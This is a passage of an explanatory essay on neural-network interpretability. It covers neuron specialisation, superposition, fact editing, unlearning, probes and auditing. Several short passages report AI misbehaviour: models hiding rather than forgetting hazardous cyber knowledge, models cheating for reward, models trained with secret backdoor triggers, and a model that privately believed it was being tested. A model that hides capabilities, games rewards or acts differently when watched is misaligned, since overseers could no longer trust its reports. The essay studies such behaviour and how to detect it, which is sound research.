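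It is easier to find something that cats and cars share after seeing the neuron respond to both. A stronger test would be to predict how the neuron responds to V shapes in other objects. Even if it does detect V shapes, that helps describe the neuron more than it shows specialisation, because removing the neuron to stop the network recognising cars would still affect how the network recognises cats.

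Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the data and model size the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If superposition were the main cause of polysemantic neurons, smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in each neuron.

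This is the best evidence in the essay, because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and the effect disappeared. However, it concerns one family of image classifiers, and "easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, another early classifier. Principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of that network than its neurons did. AlexNet also lacks the later architectural improvements, so both findings could be right.

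Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends its role to something closely related, then extends it again from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

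Recursive generalisation and superposition make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, the combinations are close to arbitrary, so knowing one of a neuron's roles tells a researcher almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalisation, knowing one role gives the researcher some idea where to look for the rest. But the neuron still has several roles, so removing it to disrupt "do it yourself" could also disrupt its response to "iy".

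Cammarata extends the claim to language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" mainly do one job, although many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and the team cannot yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In a gated MLP, the activation is a product,

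h = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream and SiLU is the function x·σ(x). With g = 2, SiLU(g) is 1.76. If u is 1.5, the activation is 2.64, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream. If u is −1.5, the activation is −2.64, and the neuron subtracts the same vector. These two cases are its positive and negative poles, and they may occur on quite different texts.

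Counting poles separately makes neurons seem more specialised than they are. A neuron whose poles each have one main job may have two jobs, and zeroing it removes both. The percentages also depend on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact numbers. For example, the "Titanic" neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One auditor might count these as offshoots of its main job, while another might count them as separate jobs.

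The essay received both extravagant praise and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's hypothesis, because a network's parts could all be readable even if people understood very few of them so far. But it counts against any suggestion that researchers are close to fully understanding these models.

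### How few neurons matter

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the hypothesis more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router activates only a few of these experts. A shared expert also processes every token.

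When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2.0, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. That is a modest drop for removing so many activations, but an average over ordinary text could hide much greater damage to an uncommon skill.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the result held in other models. For 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, these researchers measured how many neurons each needed to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, much faster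 than the share fell, so the largest model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

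Both trends are real, and quoting only one can make the same models look increasingly sparse or increasingly complicated. For localisation, the number of neurons matters more because somebody has to examine them, and a list of 286,000 is too long to read even if it leaves out almost four fifths of the model.

inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparser than the dense ones in Gemma 3, but by less than the original figure suggests.

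These counts may overestimate how many neurons it takes to produce a prediction. Both teams ranked neurons only by activation strength, which had worked no better than shuffling in the search by Shilov and colleagues. A ranking that also considered each neuron's effect on the prediction might find a much smaller sufficient set.

Preserving a model's loss can take hundreds of thousands of neurons per token even if subject–verb agreement takes only 200 and "an" takes six. The 200 neurons had to preserve only the difference between two forms of a verb, such as "have" and "has", whereas preserving the loss means preserving the model's probabilities for every possible next token, across all kinds of text. Because a whole prediction can depend on many neurons while a particular contrast depends on few, the small circuits are poor evidence against the large totals, and vice versa.

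### Whether a short description fits

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second language model then predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't make the neuron fire were random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. A neuron that responded only to tourism in Colorado could pass with the description "Colorado", because few random passages mention the state. A 95% success rate would also produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but would also flag about 5,000 in which it doesn't.

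Their other tests are harder to pass. In one, a language model used the description to predict a neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, counting only damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers could also produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised existing examples would be unlikely to help with that.

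The descriptions work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They argue that these activations matter most to the model, and their ablation result supports this. But the weaker activations remain largely undescribed, and a researcher who wants to know everything a neuron does needs descriptions of those too.

A description of when a neuron fires may also be accurate and still miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Someone who saw only the two prompts would struggle to find the connection, and an earlier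 automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

The same neuron shows why descriptions depend on the dataset. Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. They might call this one a hacking neuron if the texts came from computing forums, or a scripture neuron if they came from sermons. Each label would fit its own dataset but fail on the other. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons did change with the dataset.

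testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection against Goodfire's two pieces. Part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that succeed on ordinary documents may fail where people need them most. The post suggests testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should reveal more about the model's behaviour than one could learn by just reading the prompt. This is a gap in the evidence and not evidence that the descriptions fail.

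In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends most numbers to one expert, every neuron there will appear to respond mainly to numbers, even if it would respond to many other tokens if it received them. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them.

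To check whether the sorting was responsible, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested. The choice of expert in that model depends much less on the token's identity, so the objection may not apply there.

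Some of the selectivity may be useful even if the router produces it. In normal operation, an expert neuron never processes the tokens routed elsewhere, so a description limited to the tokens it receives can still predict its behaviour. That description would cover the router and the neuron together, and it could become wrong if further training changed the routing.

### Whether each neuron serves one behaviour

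A neuron with a short description can still have more than one function. "Makes the model write John" is short and accurate, but the neuron it describes helps produce at least two unrelated facts. A developer who removed it to erase the name of a password cracker from the model might also damage the model's recall of facts about the Bible.

Tigges and colleagues divide each neuron's activity into "modes". For each text, they trace which earlier neurons drive the activation and which later ones use the output, then group texts with similar patterns. They find that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with a far greater causal effect than the others. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

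This is better evidence of specialisation than a list of activating texts, because a mode depends on how the model uses the neuron. But one mode can serve several behaviours. For example, a researcher could describe the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in a phrase and still not predict every behaviour that removing them would disrupt.

Shone and Dunlap studied the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream. Each neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation, so they interpreted these vectors and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may not need a separate vocabulary for each layer.

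The 1% figure is evidence that a neuron does not write an arbitrary mixture on any one occasion, but it does not show that the neuron serves one behaviour across all occasions. The "John" neuron, for example, would pass the test because it writes a single concept each time.

A fact can be hard to localise even when the neurons involved are readable. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, because the model could recall the fact through several paths. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This makes them more useful for understanding how the model recalls the fact than for removing it by changing a few neurons.

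Neurons for related concepts are also likely to serve other facts. Among the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question, one prompts the model to name a capital. They tested it on 50 questions of the same kind, and by scaling its activation they could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of them. It has a clear description and a consistent effect, but removing it would be a poor way to delete the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. (In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test neurons as detectors of harmful text and study what unlearning does to them.)

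Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, are less optimistic about whole neurons, most of which they regard as polysemantic. They developed a method that splits a neuron's weights into several "vocabulary channels". It searches for these channels without running the model on any text, which avoids the bias a particular dataset could introduce.

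The method compares a neuron's weight vector w with the vectors for all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, which gives a score for each token. A direction that stands for one clear concept tends to score very high on a few tokens and near zero on the rest, a pattern with high kurtosis. The method therefore searches for a direction v close to w that has a higher kurtosis, then excludes the tokens responsible and searches again. To remove a channel, the researchers subtract its part of the weights:

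w′ = w − (w · v) v

For example, if w is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of w along v gives w′ = (0, 4). In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, removing individual channels could disable one of a neuron's functions while preserving others. It is hard to reconcile exclusivity with a single neuron having separate functions.

They are easier to reconcile with Cammarata's view. A car neuron might have separate channels for sports cars, lorries and taxis, which he would call one job. The channels are also imperfect: texts written to match a channel's description activated the neuron more than neutral texts did for between 46% and 71% of channels, depending on the layer and model, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. To distinguish related functions from unrelated ones, researchers would have to agree in advance on what counts as related.

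The headline estimate that 90% of poles have one main job has a similar problem. inneratom-ai plans to test the estimate with a labelling study, which can measure whether independent judges agree on the labels. Showing which behaviours change when a neuron is removed would still require an intervention.

### Superposition in the stream instead of the neurons

Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical, well-trained transformer compresses features through something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to networks working close to their capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress features anywhere.

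One of her reasons is that compression is more necessary in the residual stream than within MLP layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Within an MLP layer, however, each neuron has its own activation, and each layer has more than three times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

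She also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more capacity than it saved. A rough calculation shows how quickly interference can grow. Suppose that a later neuron is looking for a signal of length 1 in a stream of d dimensions, and that n other neurons have each added a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The typical interference in its reading is

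√(n / d)

In 4,096 dimensions, 41 such vectors produce interference of about 0.1, which the neuron could filter out. 4,096 vectors produce interference of about 1, as large as the signal. Real vectors vary in length and are not random, so a trained model can have less interference than this. But the calculation suggests why a network might avoid adding interference in its neurons if the stream already contains some.

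Her remaining reason is that a method for dividing a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were computing many more things than they have neurons, one would expect more active components than neurons. This evidence depends on the method, which could have missed components that are rarely active.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree that the residual stream causes interference but still describe neurons as polysemantic. They study the "virtual weight" between two parts of a model, which measures how strongly one part's output would directly affect the other. In a crowded stream, two unrelated parts can have a large virtual weight. For example, a neuron that writes "John" could happen to write partly in the direction that a later neuron for tax law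 reads. If the two are never active on the same text, the connection has no effect, but anyone reading the weights would think it did.

Turner and colleagues argue that this problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because those features would still have to communicate through the stream. The same applies to perfectly readable neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the virtual weights between learned features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together. So a researcher who finds a readable neuron can't tell from the weights alone what it influences, and has to trace its effects on real text.

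## What fails in editing, removal and detection when an assumption is false

Researchers usually localise a behaviour because they want to change it, delete it, detect it or certify that it is absent. Relying on a small set of units for this can fail for three reasons. The units may have other functions, which contradicts functional specialisation. The behaviour may depend slightly on each of many units, which contradicts sparse coding. Or other units may perform the same function, which is compatible with both assumptions but means the search has missed part of the set.

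| Use | If the units have other functions | If other units do the same job | If many units each matter slightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing | Unrelated behaviour changes too | The old behaviour can persist | Changing a few units has little effect |
| Removal | Useful abilities suffer | The model keeps the ability | A short list leaves most of the ability in place |
| Detection | False alarms | Missed cases | A few units give a weak signal |
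| Ruling a behaviour out | False alarms | False reassurance | No unit is ever clearly off |

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to edit facts by changing a few neurons. They used BERT, a 12-layer model from Google that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each of its 36,864 MLP neurons by

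Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation. The integral works out to P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. A neuron with a good substitute therefore scores low, however much it contributes.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded those that did not recur often enough across different phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That number partly reflects how they set the recurrence threshold, which they adjusted for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

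Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. A 29% fall would lower a probability of 50% only to about 36%, so most of the support for the answer comes from elsewhere.

To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the vector v that each of its neurons writes:

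v′ = v − t + 8t′

Here t is the model's vector for the old answer and t′ is its vector for the new one. The new answer became the top prediction for 34.4% of the facts tested, compared with none after edits to random neurons. For 51.5% of the facts, the old answer remained the top prediction. Either the edit was too weak or other parts of the model were still supplying the old answer.

### Causal tracing and ROME

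Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edited a whole layer's output matrix instead of individual neurons. To choose the layer, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store all its internal states.
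2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one stored state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

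Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activations on the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 random contexts. The value v* is an output that makes the model give the new answer, say "Paris". The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

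where C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*.

ROME does not require any neuron to stand for a fact. It does require different subjects to have keys that overlap little, because a subject with key k receives this fraction of the change:

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If we leave out C for simplicity and let k* be (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of an edit meant for the Space Needle.

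Sparse activity keeps this overlap small. If each subject activated a random 50 of 14,336 neurons, an unrelated subject would receive about 0.35% of the edit on average, compared with 50% if each subject activated half of the neurons. The matrix C reduces the damage in the dense case by giving less weight to what many keys share.

On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer from 22.2% to 99.8%. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact.

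### Where a fact is traced and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and applied ROME at each of those layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

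At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages overstate the case a little. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the fact and strengthening it. Here the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were nearly the same for facts that tracing placed in only a few layers.

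Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since the residual stream is a running sum, layers 4 to 9 might add 3 to the logit for "Seattle" while an edit in layer 17 adds 5 to the logit for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the contribution to "Seattle" is still there. If a new phrasing triggers only a third of the edit, "Paris" gets 1.7 and the model answers "Seattle" again.

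The finding weakens Meng and colleagues' account less than it may seem to, because they had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they deny that it shows where to intervene. If they are right, a successful edit is not evidence for a localisation, although many studies have used editing to check localisations.

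More recent work has mostly supported this conclusion. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. This is only one fact, but a method that edits one layer needs tracing to identify a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked text instead of generating it from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers.

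The LLaDA result does not contradict the result from Hase and colleagues, because they compared individual facts and the LLaDA correlation is across layers. Tracing may show which layers are generally good to edit without showing which layer is best for a given fact.

All of this evidence is about layers, and most of it is about simple facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that facts are convenient to study because each has a clear subject and target answer, and that other kinds of learning may follow different patterns. In a small study, *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) found that factual recall was localised but associative reasoning was distributed. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusions to basic facts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

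### Side effects of shared units

An edit can succeed on its target and still change something else. *COMPKE* (2025) cites several studies in which edits damaged unrelated facts or the model's reasoning. According to *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), editors that rely on causal tracing are particularly likely to disturb similar but unrelated facts. This is expected if the facts have overlapping keys.

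The same paper offers some support for localisation. Its method, which selects individual neurons, preserved similar facts better, though with some loss of fluency. Finer localisation may therefore help limit side effects, even if using tracing to choose a layer doesn't help the edit succeed.

Facts about the same relation share neurons too. Dai and colleagues found that two such facts shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, out of about four each, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Editing a model's stored fact about the capital of Ireland therefore risks changing what it outputs for the capitals of other countries. To reduce this risk, they left out any neuron that served 10% or more of the facts about the same relation.

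*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a retitled version of the study of safety neurons by Chen and colleagues, tested the neurons that matter for both safety and helpfulness. Activating them in the pattern that makes the model more helpful made it less safe, and activating them in the pattern that makes it safer made it less helpful. Leaving out these shared neurons wouldn't help much, because they are among the most important for safety. A developer would have to change when the neurons follow each pattern, rather than switch a set of them on or off.

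### Removing knowledge

Removal has stricter requirements than editing, because an edit has to make the model produce a new answer instead of the old one, while a removal has to eliminate every way the model can produce the old answer and leave everything else intact.

Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations from BERT. For each relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability of the right answer.

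| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise for other relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage is fairly specific, but "erasing" overstates it. The typical probability of the right citizenship fell only from 3.6% to 2.6%, and the model had given the right birthplaces and occupations very little probability to begin with.

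Unlearning usually means further training meant to make a model forget a subject. Developers would like to use it on dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had been through this training for hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the methods that generalised, unlearning appeared to work like a backdoor, a learned response that a certain kind of text sets off.

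According to 新智元's news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had known before unlearning. The usual test, in which the model picks a letter from A to D, can miss this. Some models scored close to 25% on it, the rate expected from guessing, even though they had retained much of the knowledge.

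A model may rank the right answer first simply because some wrong options are implausible as text, so a correct ranking isn't conclusive evidence of knowledge. A model that fails the ranking test may still produce the knowledge in answer to another kind of question. A low score shows only that one path to the knowledge is blocked, and Shone and Dunlap found in their companion study that models recall facts through several paths, so others could easily remain open.

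Whether hiding a fact is enough depends on what access people have to the model. Users of a hosted service can only send it text, so most of them may be unable to recover a well-hidden fact. Anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it or alter its neurons.

Because one neuron can serve several functions, some methods try to remove only part of what it does. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) divides a model's parameters into parts, edits those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and reassembles the parameters.

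*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, holding them at fixed values while the model runs. It reduces the large side effects of earlier versions by clamping only under certain conditions. But clamping changes the model's activations and not its weights, so the knowledge stays in the model.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. If the same computation helps a model repair software and attack it, locating that computation perfectly would only show that the two abilities can't be separated.

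### Detecting a behaviour

A detector can rely on units that merely correlate with the behaviour, even if they have other functions, as long as those functions are rarely active on the texts the detector will see. For example, the safety neurons are awkward to edit because they overlap with helpfulness, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* used them to build an effective detector that predicts whether a response will be harmful before the model writes it.

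Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using the passages that most activated each neuron, automated descriptions of it and readouts of its output. These neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A dense representation would produce exactly this gap. Suppose that harmful text raises each of 100 neurons by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the neurons otherwise vary independently. One neuron then separates harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 of a guess. Five neurons together reach 0.62, and all 100 reach 0.92. A trained classifier can use all 100, while a researcher who insists on a handful gives up most of the signal. (Real neurons are correlated, so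 adding more of them usually helps less than this.)

A single SAE feature can gather a signal from many neurons, but an SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so they can't contain any information that the activations lack. With unlimited labelled examples, the best detector that reads the activations is therefore at least as good as the best one that reads the features. Features can have an advantage only when examples are scarce or misleading, because they may help the detector learn sensible distinctions.

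*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on more than 100 datasets, under conditions that included few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

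Detection can generalise poorly when an SAE's dictionary captures a property incompletely. In a 2025 Google DeepMind report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, and no single SAE feature came close. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data well but did worse on unfamiliar requests. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

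Feature absorption can also make an otherwise good detector miss some cases. If a general feature for cyberattacks stays off whenever a narrower feature for phishing is active, a detector that relies only on the general feature will miss phishing.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means pushing a model towards a behaviour, often by changing its activations. SAE features did worse than simple baselines at both. The difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept was among the best detectors, and prompting was the best way to steer. The comparison favours methods that learn from examples of each concept. Someone with a ready-made dictionary doesn't need those examples, because they can look up a feature by its description.

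In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that features had an advantage over raw activations in a few scenarios for training classifiers to detect text about biological weapons. They still called raw activations a strong baseline and thought them preferable where performance matters most. Features may be worth the extra effort when an auditor needs to see why a detector flagged a text, or has no labelled examples.

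### Ruling a behaviour out

If researchers have found a set of deception neurons in a model, and those neurons stay inactive throughout a long test, the researchers would like to conclude that the model did not deceive anyone.

Evidence may show that the model deceives when a particular set of components is active. Concluding that the model is not deceiving because the set is inactive requires the converse, that the set is active whenever the model deceives. This holds only if all deception depends on the set, which is a different condition from the set having no other function. A set that also responds to fiction would cause false alarms, but its inactivity could still rule out deception if all deception passed through it. If a second set can also produce deception, the model can deceive while the first is inactive, even if the first is perfectly specialised.

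Some models have a second set of components that can produce the same behaviour, as with the hallucination neurons in Gemma and the backup attention heads in GPT-2. Researchers can therefore find a real cause of a behaviour, confirm that it is necessary on the prompts they test, and still miss other components that produce the behaviour on other prompts.

To show that no other route exists, researchers also need a complete list of the units that could provide one. A list of MLP neurons omits attention heads, and a list of SAE features omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which the model can still use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the components that correspond to it. Others divide the network into components and try to work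 out what each one does. Only the second approach could produce a complete list, because the first leaves open what the remaining components do. But the paper notes that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or attention heads, so it is unclear what the list should contain.

Detection requires sparse coding because a unit must have an "off" state for its inactivity to be informative. If a unit is active to some degree on every token, researchers have to choose a threshold, and a weak or unusual case of deception may fall below it. If the behaviour is a slight shift across thousands of units, each one may look normal.

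An inactive set can still be useful evidence. Suppose that 10% of models like this one are deceptive, that a test would activate the set in 80% of the deceptive ones, and that the set never activates in honest ones. After a silent test, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to 2.2%:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.022

The 80% is hard to justify. Testing the set on known cases of deception helps only to a limited extent. If the set was active in all 300 known cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Even this limit applies only to deception that resembles the 300 cases. The data don't cover a model that deceives in a way nobody has thought of, which is the case that most needs a guarantee. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly when they rest on incomplete understanding, and they list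 false confidence among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### Uses that need neither assumption in full

A detector can be useful without localising the behaviour if it works on new data similar to the data it will be used on. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to earn reward. *AI safety at the frontier: Paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that first check for jailbreaks with a probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute. Such probes may draw on thousands of neurons that also do other things, and nobody has to know which neurons produce the behaviour. Their accuracy does need rechecking when the model or its users change.

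Steering also depends little on these assumptions. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. A steering vector doesn't have to be what the model normally uses, so even the directions in the patching illusion could be used if their side effects are acceptable. Editing can work the same way if researchers measure success and side effects at each candidate layer, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* did, instead of relying on a trace.

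Units can also provide leads for an audit. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had trained to have hidden flaws. In some, a secret trigger set off the unwanted behaviour. In others, training on a narrow kind of bad conduct had made the model behave badly in general. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. A mistaken lead wastes some of the auditor's time, but the auditor can confirm a correct one by prompting the model, so the method doesn't need a complete or perfectly specialised set of neurons. The auditor may still miss some behaviours.

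Some audits don't use separate units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods, a sensible precaution because a plausible description can be wrong or incomplete.

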